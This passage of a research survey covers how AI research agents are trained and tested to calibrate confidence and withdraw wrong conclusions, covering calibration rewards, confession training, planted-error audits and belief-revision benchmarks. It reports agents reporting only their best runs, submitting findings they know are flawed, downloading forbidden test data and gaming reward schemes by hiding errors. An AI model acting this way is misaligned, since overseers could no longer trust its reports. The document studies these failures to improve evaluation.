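1. If it is right, the model earns $1 - (1-q)^2$. If it is wrong, the model earns $-q^2$.
2. The expected reward is therefore $p\,[1 - (1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2$.
3. Multiplying out gives $2pq - q^2$, which equals $p^2 - (p-q)^2$.
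4. The second part is never positive and vanishes only when $q = p$. Stating the true probability is therefore optimal, and it earns $p^2$ on average.

Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier penalty alone, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

Some other penalties would also fail, even when combined with the reward for correctness. If the penalty is the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right gets an average total reward of about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0.

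The agent has only a weak incentive to report its confidence accurately. If it is 80% sure of its filter, it receives an average reward of 0.64 for saying so and 0.60 for claiming to be certain. Because the difference is so small, training may take many examples to remove the exaggeration.

Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering general knowledge, mathematics, common sense and science.

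| Method | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate model to predict confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

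RLCR improved calibration and discrimination with hardly any loss of accuracy. The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Asking the conventionally trained model for the same analysis only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

However, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, seven times as high as on familiar ones. The model also assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. An agent with this fault could record incompatible conclusions in different parts of its notes and trust them all.

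RLCR can also reduce accuracy more than the theory suggests. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama on mathematics. Its test accuracy in mathematics was 59.5% with the ordinary reward and 52.1% with RLCR. The proof shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

In Lee and Lee's own method, the model also states its confidence in its reasoning. The reward penalises high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and any gap between the two confidence figures when the answer is right. This raised the Llama model's accuracy to 56.7%. With Qwen3-8B, calibration error on unfamiliar questions was 0.17, compared with 0.22 under RLCR.

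With the added penalties, a model no longer earns the most reward by stating its true confidence. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model whose answer had a 50% chance of being right would earn the most on average by stating 40%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from lowering the confidence of models that started out overconfident. But Qwen3-8B also got better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which a uniform reduction in confidence could not achieve.

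### DeepSeekMath-V2: judging one's own proof

In RLCR, confidence is a single number, so no one can tell from it where the mistake might be. Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to write a proof and then a critique of it, listing any faults and ending with a score.

1. They first trained a separate verifier on proofs that experts had marked 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. They trained a second checker to judge whether the faults in a critique were real, because a verifier can reach the right score while inventing errors.
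3. They then trained the proof-writing model. The verifier scored its proof, and the reward depended on both that score and how closely the model's own score agreed with it.

If $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $s'$ the model's own, the reward for a properly formatted response with a sound critique is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|).$$

| | Model calls the proof correct | Model calls the proof wrong |
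|---|---|---|
| Verifier calls it correct | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Verifier calls it wrong | 0 | 0.24 |

A model that admits its proof is wrong receives a reward of 0.24 instead of zero. It can't benefit from failing on purpose, because a correct proof earns 0.76 even if the model mistakenly judges it wrong. Its best strategy is to find and fix any faults before submitting, which is also what a research agent should do.

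This reward does not teach calibrated confidence. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being fully correct and is otherwise worthless. The model's expected reward rises with the score it gives itself, so it should declare the proof perfect. If the chance were below 50%, it should declare the proof worthless. The squared penalty in RLCR would lead it to state 60%. For a research agent, this difference matters whenever keeping a false conclusion is more or less harmful than dropping a true one.

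The reward also depends on the verifier. If the verifier overlooks a certain kind of gap, a model that reports such a gap loses reward, so training would teach it not to report them.

### Fine-tuning a model to start afresh

An agent that recognises a mistake still has to stop reasoning along the same lines. To teach this, Cheng and colleagues, who measured how failed attempts drag down later ones, built a set of artificial examples for GPT-OSS-20B:

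1. They collected 40,000 mathematics problems paired with a correct earlier solution and 40,000 paired with a wrong one.
2. For each wrong solution, they joined two pieces of the model's own writing: a check that correctly rejected the solution, and a fresh attempt written without seeing it.
3. For each correct solution, they joined a check that approved it to a fixed passage reusing its answer.
4. They fine-tuned the model to reproduce these examples.

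The model's accuracy when shown a wrong solution rose by 23 percentage points on one set of competition problems, but by only 2 to 7 points on three others. On the most recent set it reached 27.8%, less than half of what the original model scored when solving from scratch.

Failure to spot the error explains only part of this. Even when the fine-tuned model correctly rejected the old solution, its accuracy on those recent problems was 45.3%.

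The training also made the model worse at using correct solutions, although half of the examples showed it how to reuse them. The even mix of correct and wrong solutions may have been a problem. If 80% of an agent's conclusions are true, training it on examples where half the earlier solutions are wrong could make it too ready to start again. Developers of research agents would need to match the proportion of wrong solutions to the agent's real error rate, or train the agent on several proportions and tell it which one applies.

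### Training a model to report its own failings

An agent may also know about a problem and leave it out of the report because admitting it would lower the reward. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, tried to remove this motive from GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model completes its task, and the training rewards the result as usual.
2. The model then receives a request for a "confession", an account of how well it followed its instructions and where it fell short.
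3. A judge scores the confession only for honesty.
4. That score doesn't raise or lower the reward for the original task.

A model can therefore admit that it cheated on a test without losing what it gained. Joglekar and colleagues assume that telling the truth is then easier than inventing a story that would fool the judge.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so it doesn't show what share of violations went unreported. The model often confessed honestly even before this training, which improved its honesty only modestly.

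Confessions would help with some failures of research agents, such as skipping planned experiments or reporting only the best of several runs. They would help less when the agent sincerely believes a mistaken conclusion. Joglekar and colleagues found that models failed to confess mostly because they didn't realise they had done anything wrong, and an agent with a false finding is usually unaware of its mistake too. Even when an agent does confess, for example that it never retested a filter, the scaffold would have to rerun the test, or the filter would stay in the default settings.

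### Long research runs

All these methods train a model on problems that take minutes, but little published work from 2026 trains agents to revise their conclusions over long research runs. The closest examples are two discussed earlier. Hathidara trained agents to predict whether an attempt would succeed, and *The Tasteful Agent* trained a model to choose between two directions in recorded runs.

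One obstacle is that reinforcement learning needs many attempts. Damani and colleagues generated 32 responses to each of their 20,000 training questions, or 640,000 in total. Training on that scale would be impractical if each response were a research project with a week of experiments.

A single score at the end of a run also gives little information about each decision. An agent might make fifty decisions to keep or drop a conclusion and then fail because of one of them. Developers could get clearer information by saving a run at the moment of a decision and continuing it twice, once with the conclusion and once without. They could reuse the saved run many times, though each continuation would still need its own experiments.

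### Paying for withdrawals

It may seem simpler to reward an agent directly for withdrawing conclusions. Suppose it earns 1 for each true conclusion in its final report, loses 1 for each false one, and receives $w$ for each one it withdraws. Keeping a conclusion with probability $p$ of being true earns $2p - 1$ on average, so withdrawing it pays whenever

$$p < \frac{1 + w}{2}.$$

| Payment for a withdrawal | The agent should withdraw a conclusion if its chance of being true is below |
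|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.5 | 75% |
| Nothing | 50% |
| Fine of 0.5 | 25% |

The bonus leads the agent to discard conclusions too early, because dropping claims that are probably true increases its reward. It can also assert any number of weak claims, withdraw them all and collect 0.5 for each without doing any research. Someone who saw only the withdrawals might mistake this for open-mindedness.

The fine has the opposite effect, especially when errors are hard to detect. If a false claim has a chance $d$ of being caught, an agent that knows its claim is false expects to lose $d$ by keeping quiet. It does better by hiding the error whenever the fine for admitting it is larger than $d$. With a 30% chance of detection, a fine of 0.4 makes hiding worthwhile. Even with no fine, the agent can still have an incentive to keep a doubtful claim, since the claim might be true and an error might go unnoticed.

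A better method is to ignore withdrawals and score the agent's final confidence in each claim. RLCR gives the same reward to an agent that starts at 80% confidence and ends at 20% as to one that was at 20% all along, so it doesn't encourage fake changes of mind or penalize real ones.

This also rewards the agent for testing its beliefs. With an 80% chance that the filter works, the agent can expect a reward of 0.64 for answering "yes". A strong rerun has a 66% chance of showing a gain, which would raise the probability to 97%. Otherwise the probability falls to 47%, and the agent should switch to "no" with 53% confidence. Its expected reward with the rerun is

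$$0.66 \times 0.97^2 + 0.34 \times 0.53^2 \approx 0.72.$$

The rerun is worth about 0.08, so the agent should run it if it uses resources worth less than that on the same scale. The agent doesn't have to know in advance whether the result will support its conclusion.

An agent that chooses its own claims can still fill the report with trivial truths and score nearly 1 on each. It can also hide its failures if it can delete claims to avoid being scored. To prevent this, either someone else has to set the questions or the developer has to score every conclusion the agent ever relied on. The agent could also state 20% confidence in the filter but keep training with filtered data, so the developer has to check the agent's settings too.

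Scoring only the final confidence also ignores how long the agent took to find its mistake. An agent that drops the filter an hour before the deadline scores as well as one that dropped it on day three and saved a week of experiments. Developers could instead score the agent's confidence at several points during the run. Reporting its actual confidence would still be the best strategy each time, and the agent would score higher by finding its mistakes early.

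### Where the known answers come from

To score an agent's confidence, developers need to know which of its conclusions are true. They know this in a simulated laboratory because they wrote its rules. Bisht and colleagues recommend training scientific agents on existing simulators of molecules and moving objects. They cite Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), who improved a model's performance on International Physics Olympiad problems by training it on simulated data.

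But a simulator can be wrong about the real world. Bisht and colleagues cite GNoME, which predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time the work was published, and a later evaluation found that the overwhelming majority failed at least one test of novelty, practicality or usefulness. An agent trained only in simulation may also learn to assume that its instruments never break. Developers would have to add faulty sensors, leaked data and broken scripts to give the agent practice with undercutting evidence.

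Later replication can check an agent's conclusions about real research, but it is slow and sometimes wrong. Suppose developers treat the result of a strong rerun as the truth, and such reruns confirm 80% of true findings and 10% of false ones. An agent that is 95% sure of a finding would get the most reward by stating 76.5%, the chance that the rerun will confirm it. Developers can correct for this if they know the error rates. They also need to choose findings for replication at random, because an agent could otherwise learn which kinds of claim nobody checks.

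Bisht and colleagues propose collecting such records in a public register, where AI scientists would enter every hypothesis before testing it. Unlike the published literature, the register would include the hypotheses that failed. It would not show whether an agent was right to give up a hypothesis, since a true hypothesis can fail a weak test.

Developers have the most control when they plant errors themselves. They can insert a leak on day one and know exactly which later findings depend on it. But an agent may learn to recognise planted errors and still miss its own. If every training run contains an error, it may also learn to discard something every time. Some runs therefore need to contain no error, and others need to contain something that looks suspicious but is harmless.

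### Whether the trait carries over to open questions

There is moderately encouraging evidence that calibration training carries over to new subjects. RLCR more than halved calibration error on unfamiliar questions compared with the ordinary reward, though all those questions had short, known answers. Cheng and colleagues' fallback training helped far more on one set of competition problems than on three others, so the habit of starting over can carry over poorly even within mathematics.

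Nobody has shown that either kind of training makes an agent better at deciding when to abandon a conclusion in open research. But developers could train the agent on its predictions of the results of upcoming experiments, which can also be used to measure its calibration. After training on thousands of these predictions, the agent might become less certain about findings that rest on a single run.

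The agent would still learn only to predict the results of its own experiments. If test examples had leaked into the filtered training data, every rerun would show the two-point gain, and the training would reward the agent for becoming more confident that the filter works.

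## Testing whether an agent discards the right conclusions

To find out whether training has improved an agent's decisions about what to discard, developers need a test that the agent can't pass by discarding every conclusion or by keeping them all. Most benchmarks for research agents score only the finished work, so they reveal little about whether an agent discards too much or too little.

### What a score on finished work leaves out

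A good result can come from luck. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran their GPT-5 agent three times on each of five research problems, and it beat the best method they had given it in only one of the 15 runs. In that run, on explaining predictions from time series, it scored 0.589, beating the 0.463 of the published solution, which the researchers had hidden from it. It averaged 0.329 over its three runs on that problem. The scores don't show whether the agent made better decisions in its best run or happened to try a good idea.

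*FIRE-Bench* (2026) gives agents questions that published papers have already answered, and counts both the wrong conclusions they reach and the right ones they miss. But an agent may have missed a right conclusion because it never thought of it or because it reached it and then discarded it, and an evaluator can tell which only by reading the agent's trace.

A finished report can also leave out results that an agent discarded. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in Epoch AI's research test ran many nearly identical training jobs and submitted the best result for each dataset, but mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all.

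### A two-sided test

A two-sided test includes conclusions of both kinds. Researchers plant false conclusions that later evidence contradicts, and true ones that meet misleading evidence or a user who simply insists they are wrong. They then count how many of each kind the agent drops. Here are invented results for two agents:

| | False conclusions dropped | True conclusions dropped | Difference between the rates |
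|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Agent B | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 |

Agent A drops ten more false conclusions than agent B but also 25 more true ones, so agent B is the better judge. An agent that drops everything or nothing scores zero, whereas an agent whose beliefs never change gets a perfect Martingale Score. The models asked "Are you sure?" in the FlipFlop experiment would score only 0.12 on this test.

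The difference weights both rates equally, which may not suit a real project. If 80 of an agent's 100 conclusions are true, agent A would keep 2 false ones and drop 48 true ones, while agent B would keep 6 false ones and drop 8 true ones. Agent A would do less harm only if keeping a false conclusion were more than ten times as harmful as dropping a true one.

Even in that case, it might be better to make agent B more willing to drop conclusions. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) separates a model's judgement from its willingness to concede, using signal detection theory. In this theory, an agent feels some pull towards giving up each conclusion, and gives it up if the pull exceeds a fixed criterion. The pull follows one bell curve for false conclusions and another for true ones. If $H$ is the share of false conclusions dropped, $F$ the share of true ones dropped, and $z$ converts a share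 into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves. Response bias, $c$, is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means that the agent gives up conclusions readily. Agent A has a sensitivity of 1.03 and a bias of −0.77, and agent B has a sensitivity of 1.81 and a bias of 0.38. If agent B lowered its criterion until it dropped 45 of the 50 false conclusions, as agent A did, under the theory it would drop 15 true ones, half as many as agent A.

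*Correction or Manipulation?* estimates both quantities for five types of user pressure at different strengths. This can show whether a model gives in more readily as a user becomes more insistent without adding information.

### Misleading evidence and mere pressure

Researchers can't always score a decision by whether the conclusion was true. Suppose the data filter works, but a strong rerun shows no gain. The probability that it works falls from 80% to 47%, so the agent should discard the conclusion if keeping a false one and discarding a true one are equally harmful. Scoring by truth would penalise this correct decision. It would be fairer after a weak rerun with no gain, because the probability falls only to 72% and the agent should keep the filter.

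*Resist and Update* (2026) solves this problem in simple artificial worlds, where every piece of evidence has a stated reliability and a program can calculate exactly what the model should believe. The same disagreement from a user appears in several versions. The model should change its estimate when the user is a reliable witness, but not when the user only applies pressure or mentions their prestige.

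*FIGS* (2026) traces this distinction to a 1955 study by the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, which separated agreeing with people to be accepted from agreeing because their opinions are evidence. A test should cover both kinds of agreement because, as *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns, making a model less inclined to side with users can also make it worse at responding to good evidence.

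*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) presents each question in four ways: alone, with pressure from a user, with new information, and with both. When both are present, the model's original answer, the user's answer and the answer the information supports all differ, so the reply shows whether the model kept its original answer, gave in to the user or updated on the information.

Pressure can also come from a supervisor. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher*, a supervisor orders the agent to alter a result because their hypothesis predicts about 0.85. Refusing takes integrity more than judgement, since the agent knows the order is wrong. It would be harder to respond well to a supervisor who only remarked that the filter's gain looked implausible.

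### Delay, leftovers and disclosure

Before counting withdrawals, researchers have to confirm that the agent held the conclusion. *Resist and Update* does this by recording the model's own answer first and measuring changes from that answer. During a long run, researchers can check whether the agent relied on the planted finding in later experiments.

Three further measures show how well the agent carried out a withdrawal:

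- *Delay* is the number of steps between the first evidence that justified dropping a conclusion and the agent's decision to drop it. Suppose agent B drops 35 false conclusions after four steps each and keeps the other 15 for the remaining 40 steps of the run. Its average delay is four steps if researchers count only the withdrawals, but almost 15 if they count every false conclusion.
- *Leftovers* are later claims that still rest on the dropped one. Researchers should also count sound claims that the agent dropped unnecessarily. After a leak in the filtered data, the agent in the earlier example should drop four of its six findings. If it kept the finding about network width and dropped the one about longer training, it would drop the right number but make one mistake of each kind.
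- *Disclosure* is whether the final report states that the agent held the conclusion and why it gave it up.

An agent that expresses doubt about a conclusion but still submits it has not withdrawn it. Fei and colleagues tell their judges not to be swayed when an agent describes its own faults, because agents often name the central defect in their work and then submit the finding unchanged. In a chemistry example from Ríos-García and colleagues, an agent proposed a molecular structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the structure anyway. Fei and colleagues also tell judges not to penalize a final conclusion for an early version that the agent abandoned.

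### Benchmarks of belief revision

Several benchmarks already test both kinds of mistake in short reasoning problems. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, introduced one called Belief-R. In an example, the model reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads one of two further sentences:

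- One says that she will study late there if the library stays open. This suggests an extra requirement, so the model should now answer that she may or may not study late.
- The other says that she will study late there if she has textbooks to read. This is just another reason to study, so the conclusion stands.

The benchmark averages a model's accuracy on the two kinds of problem. A model that always kept its first conclusion would score 50%, and so would one that always switched to "may or may not". The best of about 30 models scored only about 50%. Models that were better at updating were usually worse at keeping conclusions that still held, and asking them to reason step by step barely helped.

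Some of these failures may be due to flawed scoring in the benchmark. In formal logic, the first two sentences imply that the student will study late, whatever the third one adds. Wilie and colleagues based the correct answers on how most human readers understood the sentences, so a strictly logical model would lose marks.

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) largely avoids this ambiguity by changing one premise in a way that has a known effect on the answer. The change adds support, removes support, adds a fact that defeats the conclusion, or adds something irrelevant. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, handled every case of added support but failed every case where support was removed or a defeating fact was added. The last two kinds of change are roughly the undercutting and rebutting cases that a research agent has to handle. An even smaller model answered "uncertain" to every changed problem and was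 right 40% of the time. Each model was tested on only 20 or 30 problems, so the exact rates mean little.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on real biological data. The model receives a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. It then sees up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each one states how probable the hypothesis is. An experiment the model never sees determines the right answer.

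Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed their estimates in the right direction on average and ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than what always predicting 50% would score. All the models tested also changed their estimates by more than the results justified.

Igoe and colleagues measure this overreaction with $\beta$, the share of each change in the log-odds that was justified. It ranged from 0.13 for a small untrained model to 0.89 for a version trained with a Brier-score reward, and the two leading models fell in between. An agent with a $\beta$ of 0.5 would often discard conclusions too early. If it lowered the filter's chance of working from 80% to 50% after a bad result, it should on average have lowered it only to 67%.

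A test can also vary the strength of the evidence. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) did this with reports about a patient's breathing. Subtle, moderate and strong signs of improvement lowered a model's estimate of the risk that the patient would need a ventilator by 12, 19 and 26 percentage points. Repeated or neutral information changed the estimate little on average. A similar test for a research agent could compare its responses to one failed rerun, three failed reruns and the same failed rerun reported twice.

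In all these benchmarks, the model receives tidy evidence and has no earlier work of its own to discard. An agent could do well on them and still keep a filter it had used for three days, despite evidence that the filter was wrong.

### Planted errors in research claims

*DiscoveryAgent* describes a more realistic source of test cases. Its research system saves every step, and separate audit agents can search the saved record. One test used 50 claims from a report about classifying stars. The researchers corrupted 25 of them, using eight kinds of corruption such as changing a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation procedure that never took place.

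With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the audit scored 0.965 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found. That is about two mistakes per 50 claims. Lower F1 scores are harder to interpret, because an auditor that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.67. Agents A and B would score 0.72 and 0.78, so their F1 scores reflect little of the difference between them.

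The audit depended on how well the record was organised. When the auditors examined a simpler coding agent's record, all three missed that its report had left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the record but scattered across separate experiments.

Eight machine-learning researchers spent up to an hour looking for 36 planted errors in an agent's paper. The four who had an audit agent found 3.5 on average, while the four who had only the paper and code found 0.25. Even those with the audit agent missed about nine in ten errors on average.

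These tests measure how well an auditor finds errors in finished work, not whether the original agent would withdraw the wrong claims. Researchers could test withdrawal by putting the same corrupted claims into an agent's notes midway through a run and letting it continue.

An audit agent also found a real error in a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations. The research agent had downloaded the test data despite instructions not to. The researchers discarded all work after the fifth round and continued from the state saved at that point, with stricter controls.

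### Tracing numbers to the right experiment

To find leftovers in a report, researchers need to know which run each number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined this in papers that agents wrote on the open research problems in *Into the Unknown*. Of the 256 numbers they labelled from 18 papers, 211 were results. The agents' files did not properly support 53 of these results. Most of the 53 (47) were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In one paper, the agent reported the baseline model's result as the proposed method's.

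A check that only looks for a number somewhere in the files therefore accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Suppose an agent drops the filter after a failed rerun but reports the two-point gain as the rerun's result. This check would find that number in the day-one log and accept it.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. To guard against coincidence, it tests whether slightly altered numbers would match equally well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were properly supported. But most of the numbers it did not certify were supported too (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so an agent that can't trace a number should look further rather than discard the claim.

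### Threats to validity

An auditor might detect a planted error from its wording, without checking the evidence. *DiscoveryAgent* tested for this by giving the auditor the corrupted reports without the research records. The auditor's F1 score fell to between 0.14 and 0.32, so it could not reliably find the errors from the wording alone. The paper also used Claude models to write the corruptions and GPT-5.6 models to look for them, which makes it less likely that an auditor recognised its own style.

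A model may check its conclusions more carefully than usual if it suspects it is being tested. Researchers can compare runs in which the model mentions a possible test in its trace with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying errors from ordinary work, such as the downloaded test data, but they can't calculate what share of these errors an agent finds because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

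The instructions can also force a bad decision, as may have happened when Kirgis and colleagues required every agent to produce a paper. A fair test should accept "nothing found" as an answer but also include cases where there is something to find. Otherwise an agent could do well by always giving up, much as Dhanda's smallest model always answered "uncertain".

Judges can share an agent's blind spots or apply different standards. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 repeat the integrity check on 30 of the papers from *Into the Unknown*, it passed 12, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. Nobody established which judge was closer to the truth. When Claude Opus 5.5 checked individual numbers, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. When both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases that the researchers had not used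 for tuning.

Planted errors reduce the need for a judge, because the researchers know which claims they altered. However, *BeliefScope* (2026) cites research showing that a required response format can change models' scores and rankings.

Long runs are also expensive, so researchers seldom have enough of them. Agents A and B differ by 0.30 in the invented results. If all the planted conclusions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.22, small enough to show that agent B is better. But the 100 conclusions, five false and five true in each of ten runs, are not independent, because an agent that becomes doubtful early in a run may doubt everything after it. If decisions about the same kind of conclusion within a run had a correlation of 0.3, the margin would grow to about 0.33, and the difference could be due to chance.

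Researchers would then need about 24 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 of model usage per run, and at that rate the runs would cost $72,000 per agent. Continuing saved runs from just before each decision would cost less, but continuations of the same run share a history, so they provide less information than separate runs.
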